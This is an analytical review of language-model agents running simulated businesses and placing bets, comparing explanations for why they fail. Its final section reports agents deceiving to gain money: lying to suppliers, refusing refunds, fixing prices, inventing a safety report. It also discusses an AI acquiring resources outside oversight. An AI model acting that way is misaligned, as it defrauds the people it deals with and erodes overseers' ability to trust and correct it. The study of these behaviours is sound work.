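Deb and Krishnan compared each agent's costs with those of two programs. A simple rule tops up the stock to a fixed level every week and ignores all signs of trouble. A reference program sees the same reports as the agent and uses probability theory to choose its orders. The score is

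skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference program).

On one set of events, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, the agent saved $562 and the reference program saved $2,169, so the agent's score was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means an agent did worse than the simple rule.

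| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 runs |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 runs |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 runs |

All four models recognised most problems, usually within a week, but two of them would have saved money overall by ignoring the reports and following the simple rule.

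The agents made different mistakes when shipping was disrupted. In one run, Sonnet 5 correctly identified that congestion had blocked the port and stopped ordering by sea. But it still counted 104 units in transit as available stock, and had nothing to sell for four weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 more units when 117 were already on the way and customers bought about 20 a week.

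An agent can name a problem without knowing how long it will last. The reference program had the exact probabilities, while the models had only a general description, so missing knowledge may explain part of the gap. It doesn't explain why the models did worse than the simple rule, which used no information about the problems.

When an agent can state a rule but fails to follow it, software can sometimes apply the rule instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that write a correct program for a problem but cannot follow its steps themselves, and recommends running the program. Similarly, a shop could have a program check every job against the agent's deadline formula, as long as the formula is right.

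### Betting after a loss

Some agents respond to a loss by taking more risk. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine. It paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so every dollar bet returned 90 cents on average. The models could stop at any time.

When every bet was $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of its games. When the models could bet any amount from $5 to $100, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%. In these variable-bet games, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by 58% on average after a single loss. With fixed bets, that share rose by 10%, and only because they had less money left.

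In a further test, LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose its stake once at the start, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger lies in choosing a stake after a loss. However, with a fixed stake the model usually stopped at its first loss, so it also played far fewer rounds.

All six models are small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026. An instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the difference between fixed and variable betting in every model that showed one, so prompting can correct at least part of this failure.

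Stronger models also lost money in a more realistic test. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had five models bet on a season of English Premier League football, using detailed historical data. Each model played the season five times, and every model lost money on average, with losses ranging from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5.

A standard formula, the Kelly criterion, gives the share of their money that bettors should stake:

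*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*,

where *p* is the chance of winning and *r* the profit per dollar if the bet wins. With a 55% chance of doubling the stake, *f* is 10%. With a 50% chance it is zero, so a bettor who overestimates *p* will bet when it would be better not to.

Nearly every model discussed this formula. In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for it but never used the code to place a bet. Kimi K2.5 did this in one run, partly because it kept misformatting its tool calls, and later accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match. Opus 4.6 repeatedly recognised that its statistical model was unreliable for newly promoted teams but still followed the model's tips.

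In one run, GPT-5.4 did learn from its losses. After concluding from its results that it couldn't beat the bookmakers, it bet pennies for the rest of the season. It couldn't stop completely because the rules required at least one bet per matchday.

Runs that kept adapting lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs that never adapted. But the adaptive runs that Grady and colleagues name came from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 lost 11.2% across all its runs. The comparison may mainly show that better models adapt more.

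### Live trading

Trading contests have produced similar losses. In late 2025, the company nof1 ran the first season of Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and GPT-5 with $4,126. The contest lasted just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

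In the next contest, Grok 4.20 gained 12% on average and made money in all four competitions (ForkLog, 2025), but it finished last in YC-Bench. Short contests are weak evidence of skill. ThinkAdvisor (2026) notes that most trading arenas close quickly, perhaps because the models mostly lose money. However, *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that some agents traded profitably, and *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that some of 21 models adapted to new information over 50 days.

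*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two much larger groups of agents over about six months. In the newer group, most accounts used simulated money at real prices. The agents could borrow to increase their positions, and if the price moved far enough against a position, the exchange closed it at a loss, which is called *liquidation*.

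The designers tried to make the agents more careful by having them calculate how far a price could move before liquidation. Agents stated this figure in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but did not take smaller positions. Agents that stated the figure also had a higher liquidation rate, 5.8% compared with 1.2%.

This apparent gap between knowing and doing may partly reflect the agents' limited control. Their users set a risk level with a slider, and Barton and colleagues found that such settings largely determined how much the agents borrowed. An automatic rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position over the agents' own exits, but the agents would still have lost money.

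Taking notes did not help these agents either. Agents that wrote more notes tended to earn less, although this may be because losing agents have more to write about. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that had been deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

### Noisy and delayed losses

A human would also learn very little from some losses. In *KellyBench*, the bookmakers' margin costs a bettor with no special knowledge about 5% of each stake on average. But a single bet at roughly even odds either loses the whole stake or nearly doubles it, so the average return after 200 equal bets has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Even after a whole season, you can't reliably tell this bettor from one who breaks even by looking at their results.

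Trading results are also very noisy. Barton and colleagues found that one agent could lose $88 while an identical agent running 15 minutes apart gained $21. Human traders on the same exchange closed 50% of their trades at a profit over four days, compared with 41% for the agents. But trades on the same day tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the usual margins of error about 2.5 times too small. The corrected margin for the agents' figure is about 13 percentage points either way, so the difference could be luck.

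A loss may also become obvious only when it is too late to correct. *GovSim*, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), is an early example. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each decides how much to catch every month, and the remaining fish then double. If each catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake recovers fully. If each catches 12, the lake recovers to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, so in the third month they can no longer catch 12 tons each. Until then, each agent's catch looks successful, and the shrinking stock is the only warning.

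Agents in *GovSim* have often depleted a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests that they may fail to predict the long-term consequences of their actions. One careful agent also can't prevent a collapse if the others keep overfishing. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), a prompt led the agents to consider what they shared and how to divide it, and all five chose to catch 10 tons in the first month, so they could work out the right catch without first experiencing a collapse. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) includes a version better suited to testing learning, in which the lake's capacity shrinks and an initially safe catch becomes too large.

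*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites research on human communities that have preserved shared resources through monitoring and gradually increasing penalties. A business could similarly warn an agent early, for example with a forecast of next month's cash, instead of waiting for the cash to run out.

Noise and delay explain much less in YC-Bench. The simulation has no random disruptions, and an agent finds out about a failed job by its deadline. If one in five jobs for an honest client failed, the chance of failing the first three would be 0.8%, so three failures in a row would be a strong reason to avoid a client. YC-Bench did not test any people, so nobody knows how quickly a human manager would stop working for the dishonest clients.

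## Whether the failures share a cause that better tools cannot remove

An agent in YC-Bench might keep working for a dishonest client for several reasons. Its instructions may push it to take on too many jobs. It may be unable to learn from experience as an employee would. Or it may have all the information it needs and weigh the risks badly. People who build and study agents have given each of these explanations for why agents fail at work in general.

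### Three accounts

The *harness account* comes from Anthropic's explanation of Project Vend. After the second phase, Anthropic said the model was very intelligent but had lacked the right tools for running a business. Anthropic had found that better tools and prompting quickly improved its models' performance in other fields, and it expected the same for shops. It blamed the discounts separately on the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant.

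If this account is right, the same model should make far fewer mistakes with better tools, and most of those that remain should come from being too generous. The second phase broadly fits. Claudius became reliable with customers who acted in good faith but remained easy to exploit, and Anthropic wrote that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide. But the models also changed, and their improvement could explain the results almost as well.

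The *learning account* comes from *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements with practice. He says a language model can't do this, and its user can do little more than rewrite its instructions. He compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and gives the next student written notes on what went wrong. Students wouldn't learn to play this way, even if the notes kept improving.

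Patel accepts that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one and replaces a bad paragraph with his own, its next suggestions can be good. But the model loses what it learned when the session ends, and he doubts that a written summary can preserve it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does.

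In a later essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel points out that developers were paying for practice environments in which models rehearse skills such as using a web browser. He argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicts that developers will soon release something they call continual learning, but that human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to the first essay, Zvi Mowshowitz is less pessimistic about many of these obstacles.

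Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, partly agrees with Patel. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still a decade away*, he says agents can't yet replace an employee or intern, in part because "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." But he considers this lack of lasting learning one weakness among several, and says agents also lack intelligence, can't handle enough kinds of input and are bad at using computers. He compares what a model retains from training to a hazy recollection and the text in its context window to working memory, which suggests that good notes should help a lot if the agent sees them at the right time.

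The learning account predicts that an agent will be little better at its job in the last month than in the first, even with accurate notes, but it gives no reason to expect particular trouble with decisions that require no experience of the business.

According to the *judgement account*, models choose badly when they have to act under uncertainty, whatever the length of the task. Chen and colleagues come closest to this view. They observe that most agents in CEO-Bench make valid tool calls and database queries, but that the agents fail when their actions have to build on one another while feedback is late, important facts are hidden and the market keeps changing. However, Chen and colleagues also treat long runs as a difficulty in their own right, so they don't claim that length is irrelevant. If the judgement account is true, an agent with good tools and complete notes will still make poor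 choices from the first week.

More than one of these accounts could be true, but their predictions differ enough for experiments to help tell them apart.

### A start-up against a fixed program

The company in CEO-Bench, NovaMind, sells software subscriptions and begins with $1 million and no customers. Its potential customers fall into 26 groups with different budgets and standards, and competitors keep raising customers' expectations. The agent can search 19 database tables and read simulated social media, but it never sees how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. At the start of each simulated week, the harness clears everything from the context window except the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit.

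Chen and colleagues ran sixteen models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table shows six of the models and a rule-based baseline.

| Manager | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
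| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

Only the first three models in the table ever finished with more than the starting $1 million, and none matched the baseline. The baseline sets its prices once and sells to a single group of customers. Each day it spends $6,000 improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 on advertising. It adjusts its computing capacity to demand and cuts spending when cash runs low, but it does no market research and never changes its strategy.

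The comparison makes the baseline look better than it is. Chen and colleagues chose it from 24 versions after running each for the full 500 days with the same random seed that the agents faced. They also told it which advertising channel works best for each customer group, while the agents have to work this out from their results.

The baseline's success is mixed evidence for the learning account. The program learned nothing during its run, so an agent doesn't need to learn on the job to make a lot of money at NovaMind. But the designers had already learned from experience by trying 24 plans and keeping the best, while each agent started every run afresh. A fairer experiment would give an agent 24 practice runs and let it keep its notes. If it then matched the baseline, lack of experience would be the main explanation for its earlier results, but if it still fell short, poor judgement would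 be a better one.

The harness account explains this result less well. The agents could write and run Python programs, so they could have written a simple program like the baseline and followed it, although they would have had to find the best advertising channel themselves. The harness clearly matters, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned less when Chen and colleagues moved them to commercial coding harnesses. But those harnesses were more elaborate, so adding tools is not a reliable remedy.

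The advertising data is some of the best evidence for the judgement account. An agent that chose channels at random would put 20% of its spending for a customer group into the best channel for that group. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did better, but Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse, even though the database recorded where new customers had come from. In the first four weeks of the run, these three models also made much larger errors when they forecast their cash four weeks ahead. A loss of coherence over months can't explain such early errors. A lack of experience can't explain the gap between the models either, because they all had equally little.

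Every model lost money in the 50-day version of CEO-Bench. This is weaker evidence for the judgement account, because even in Fable 5's best full-length run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million. An agent that knows the run is about to end should spend less, so the size of its loss is better evidence of poor judgement than the fact that it lost money.

Removing the competitors made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This fits both the learning and judgement accounts, because an agent can do badly in a changing market either by failing to learn or by misreading market signals.

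A high final balance doesn't necessarily mean a healthy company. Opus 4.8 lost all its customers partway through its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420. Running the company down can be a sensible strategy when the run has a known end date and only cash counts, but it would leave the owner of a real business with cash and nothing left to sell.

### Eight companies in one market

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies run by different models in the same market for 500 simulated days. Each company started with $500,000, and its agent revised prices, stock, marketing and research every seven days. To measure an agent's contribution, Yan and colleagues reran the market with a rule-based program in its place, keeping the other seven agents.

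Each model's average covers 24 results. GPT-6 Astra gained about $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. The rule-based program lost $47,000, less than any of the other five models. The worst, Doubao Seed 1.8, lost $435,000.

In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of three runs and never caught up with the baseline. In CEO Arena, it never went bankrupt and beat the baseline program. Yan and colleagues also tuned their program, but in 75 separate simulated worlds and for a market with nine companies instead of eight. This fairer baseline may help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol beat the program, but it can't explain why the model never went bankrupt there. How well a model manages a company evidently depends a lot on the company and the market.

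All eight agents had the same harness, a persistent memory file, and weights that stayed fixed during the run. Because all the agents had fixed weights, this limit on learning can't explain the gap of more than $550,000 between the best and worst models. It could still keep all of them from earning as much as an experienced person would. The harness could explain part of the gap, since it may have suited some models better than others.

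Yan and colleagues looked for explanations in the agents' notes and accounts. GPT-6 Astra repeatedly cut excess stock and unused capacity. GPT-5.6 Sol spent more on marketing and capacity, then shrank the company as demand weakened. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote rules for when to reverse a change in prices or budgets. All three agents adjusted their spending to demand, and Yan and colleagues suggest this helped them succeed. The researchers haven't tested whether another agent would do better with the same habits.

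An agent can also make money at its rivals' expense. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the program, its company's result improved by $132,000 on average, but the seven rivals' combined result fell by $221,000. When GPT-6 Astra replaced it, its company's result improved by $116,000 and the rivals' combined result rose by $350,000. Each average comes from only three comparisons, and the results vary widely. They are a reason to be cautious about using profit to measure skill in a shared market, since an agent's profit depends partly on how the others respond to it.

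### Consequences that arrive weeks later

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulation in which mistakes take weeks to show up. An agent spends 90 days buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler that sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. Every morning the agent starts a new conversation, in which it sees its own notebook and can search the company's records before ordering stock.

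Sales records can mislead the agent because they understate demand when a shelf is empty. In some versions, a restaurant that receives too little also cuts its later orders. After three weeks of deliveries 10% short, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of that restaurant's business. The agent can prevent this with *shortfall cover*, a standing instruction to buy missing goods at a local market for about two and a half times the wholesale price.

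Each of the six simulated businesses has three versions. The first is normal, the second has short deliveries drive customers away, and the third adds a cheapest supplier that becomes unreliable from day 21. All three look identical on the first day and have the same tools, instructions and length, so differences between their results come mainly from the delayed effects and how the agent handles them.

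Bansal and colleagues scored 859 runs by sixteen models. Only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 did better on average than a fixed reordering rule, which made $6,412 a quarter, and they beat it by between $863 and $1,337. A program that follows experienced wholesalers' practices made $10,795, over $3,000 more than any model.

Some models did well until decisions had delayed costs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made an average of $7,745 in normal quarters and lost an average of $8,426 in quarters with delayed costs, a difference of about $16,200. The fixed rule's profit fell by only about $5,500.

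For nine of the models, Bansal and colleagues also compared what the agents wrote with what they did. Agents recorded a demand forecast for a product in 136 cases, and in 107 of those they stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. After seven days without broccoli, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned a modest increase, but was out of stock again on nine of the next ten days. When the researchers replayed 50 episodes with the larger orders that the agents' own notes called for, the company's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, though caution about perishable goods might justify some of the small orders.

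The agents handled dissatisfied customers in a similar way. Short deliveries reduced later orders in 323 quarters, and agents wrote down the connection 69 times. They extended cover to all six customers within three days in only 12 cases. Grok 4.7 wrote down the connection in 26 runs but never acted on it that quickly.

Forgetting can't explain these cases well, because the notebook was in front of the agent every morning. Patel could reply that he would expect this, since reading a note is different from having learned a skill. Poor judgement could also explain them, because the agent had the relevant fact and still made a poor choice.

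The best buyers depended more on a good early policy than on learning later. By day 14, Gemini 4 Carbon had full cover in both the normal and the customer-loss quarters, and GPT-6 Astra had extensive cover in both. Of the fifteen models that Bansal and colleagues tracked from then on, none reliably increased its cover more in the customer-loss quarters than in the normal ones, although some may have learned in the first two weeks.

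### Attempts to repair one model

Bansal and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model whose weights are public. The table gives its average results for one business they used for development. A run that ended early because the model failed counted as a loss of $25,000.

| Setup | Average result per quarter | Quarters completed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting instructions | −$8,599 | 7 of 9 |
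| Demand formula and trade advice added | −$15,188 | 7 of 12 |
| Limits on output added as well | −$967 | 6 of 6 |
| Two rules on customers and stock added as well | $1,216 | 11 of 12 |
| Further training added as well | $2,419 | 12 of 12 |
| Both rules and the limits, without the formula | −$5,087 | 12 of 12 |

The demand formula corrects for empty shelves. If a product sold 9 kg on a day when its shelf was empty for 8 of the 16 selling hours, the estimated demand is 9 × 16/8, or 18 kg. Removing the formula from the instructions cost about $6,300 a quarter. A calculation aid like this helps an agent whose main mistake is ordering too little.

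The formula and trade advice raised the average result by $959 when the model took over other businesses on day 60 and ran them to the end of the quarter. Over full quarters, the same instructions made results about $6,600 worse. That decline is about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could explain part of it. Four of the five failed runs stopped because the model exceeded its output limit, and spoilage doubled. An owner who tries new instructions for a month can't assume they will work for a whole quarter.

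The model completed every quarter when it was told to make no more than about 15 tool calls at a time and to do its sums in the database. Two further rules required it to cover every customer from the first day and to hold no more stock than would sell before its price dropped. Together, these two rules improved results by $10,616 in quarters when customers could leave but worsened them by $9,346 in normal quarters. The model had become more careful in every quarter, even when it didn't need to be.

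Training the model was harder than changing its instructions. When Bansal and colleagues rewarded good decisions about a single product, the model scored better on those decisions, but the company's 90-day profit fell. A good order for onions can use up cash or delivery space that other products need. The researchers had more success when they restored a morning from an earlier run by a leading model, let Qwen3.8-27B play out the rest of the quarter several times, and rewarded the attempts that beat the original run.

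The trained model lost an average of $4,495 on a business it had never seen, compared with $5,984 before training. The difference of $1,489 had a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance. The change in behaviour was clearer. The model withdrew customers' cover 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, although it recognised the effect of empty shelves about as often as before (in 86% of cases, compared with 85%).

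The trained model kept its customers supplied but paid too much for stock. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and almost 90% of its emergency spending came when affordable wholesale offers were available. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a rule limiting its stock caused the overspending. The rule had been part of the best setup for the development business, but in this business it left the model with less than a day's stock when deliveries took longer than a day.

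These results support part of each account. Changes to the instructions alone improved the average by almost $10,000 a quarter, partly by preventing failed runs, which strongly supports the harness account. But the researchers, not the agent, learned the rules in those instructions from the records of other businesses, which fits the learning account. Changing the weights also made the model act more consistently on something it already recognised, which written notes often fail to do. The expensive emergency purchases show that poor judgement remained after both kinds of help.

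The researchers did not give the improved instructions to the sixteen leading models, so it is unclear how much such instructions would narrow the gap between those models and the experienced buyer.

No single account explains all five failures. Missing information explains many sales below cost and probably Claudius's invented payment account, but not why an agent ignores its own notebook. The lack of lasting learning explains why agents repeat mistakes, but not why one concluded that its business had collapsed when a delivery was a few hours late. Weak judgement explains that error, but training to please people better explains why agents invent a pricing team or an inspection report for the person asking.

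The benchmarks show one weakness that contributes to several of the failures, which is that agents don't always act on what they know. Training reduced this weakness in one model, so fixing it may not require a new kind of model.

### Higher scores in Vending-Bench 2

Vending-Bench 2 scores have risen over the generations, though not with every model. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, well above Gemini 3 Pro's average of about $5,500. According to Chen and colleagues, the later Claude Fable 5 averaged about $5,700 at a high reasoning setting. Fable 5 was the best model in CEO-Bench, so its lower vending score doesn't mean it is a worse manager in general. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the summer 2026 competition, but it faced rival agents there, so its score isn't directly comparable.

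The higher scores are good evidence that agents can now run a simple business for a simulated year, find workable suppliers and restock regularly. Chen and colleagues note that gains in Vending-Bench 2 accumulate fairly steadily once an agent has found good products and suppliers. NovaMind had to spend heavily for weeks before it earned anything, and a new shop with a lease and employees is closer to NovaMind's situation.

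The amounts are also small for a real shop. Opus 4.6 started with $500 and made about $7,500 in a simulated year, which would pay one month's rent at Andon Market. A shop with that rent can't survive a long period of poor sales the way a vending machine that costs $2 a day can.

Opus 4.6 also raised its score by refusing refunds and lying to suppliers, which would probably cost a real shop more. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Andon Market opened, was still losing money months after Opus 4.6 set its record. The losses are weak evidence about Luna's ability because the shop's rent is high, but they show that a high score for one model doesn't guarantee that a closely related model will run a shop profitably.

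### Money and deception

After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic wrote that an AI that could earn money and improve itself without human help would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life." Criminals could use such an agent to finance their activities, and a more capable AI might have its own reasons to acquire resources without oversight. Anthropic also warned that agents built on similar models might fail for similar reasons, so one kind of mistake could spread through many businesses.

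None of the real businesses comes close to this, because people signed the leases, obtained permits, stocked the shelves and could overrule the agent. The simulations offer more reason to take the possibility seriously. GPT-6 Astra made an average of $7,749 per quarter in SMB Bench, and the model cost $213 per run. The simulated profit might not carry over to a real company, but the cost of running the model is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

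An agent that wants to accumulate money also has to keep it. Claudius failed to do this at the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters talked it into giving away its inventory. Being easily persuaded makes an agent a poor shopkeeper, but it also makes it easier for people to take money and control away from the agent. Fixing this weakness would help honest owners, but it would also remove an obstacle for an agent with harmful goals.

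Another argument is that language models become able to deceive people before they can run organisations. Running an organisation takes thousands of consistent decisions about money, stock and staff, and a few bad ones can ruin it. A lie can succeed in a single message, and language models are best at producing convincing text. If the argument is right, the first serious harm from business agents is more likely to come from fraud and dishonest bargaining than from a highly capable company run by AI. People would also have a chance to notice and correct the deception while the agents still depended on them.

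The evidence partly supports this order. A model can engage in misconduct without being good at running a company. Claude Fable 5 fixed prices and lied to a supplier in simulations, yet it went bankrupt in one of its three CEO-Bench runs. Even the small model gpt-oss-20b invented a safety inspection report after noting in its reasoning that it had none.

But most successful deceptions in these experiments targeted simulated suppliers or other agents. The clearest lies to people were to Andon Labs employees, who knew the facts and were testing the agents. These results are weak evidence that an agent could fool a careful person with something to lose.

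A single lie is also much easier than a long deception, which takes many of the same skills as running a business. To keep up a deception, the agent has to remember what it told each person, keep its false records consistent and adjust the story when facts change. Agents that forget their staff handbook or lose track of their orders would probably struggle with this too.

Ability alone doesn't determine the order, either. Opus 4.8 was less deceptive than earlier models, apparently because Anthropic had removed some of the business training those models received. A fairer comparison would have the same agent run a company honestly for 90 days and, in a separate run, hide a loss for 90 days from an auditor who can check its statements against the bank account.
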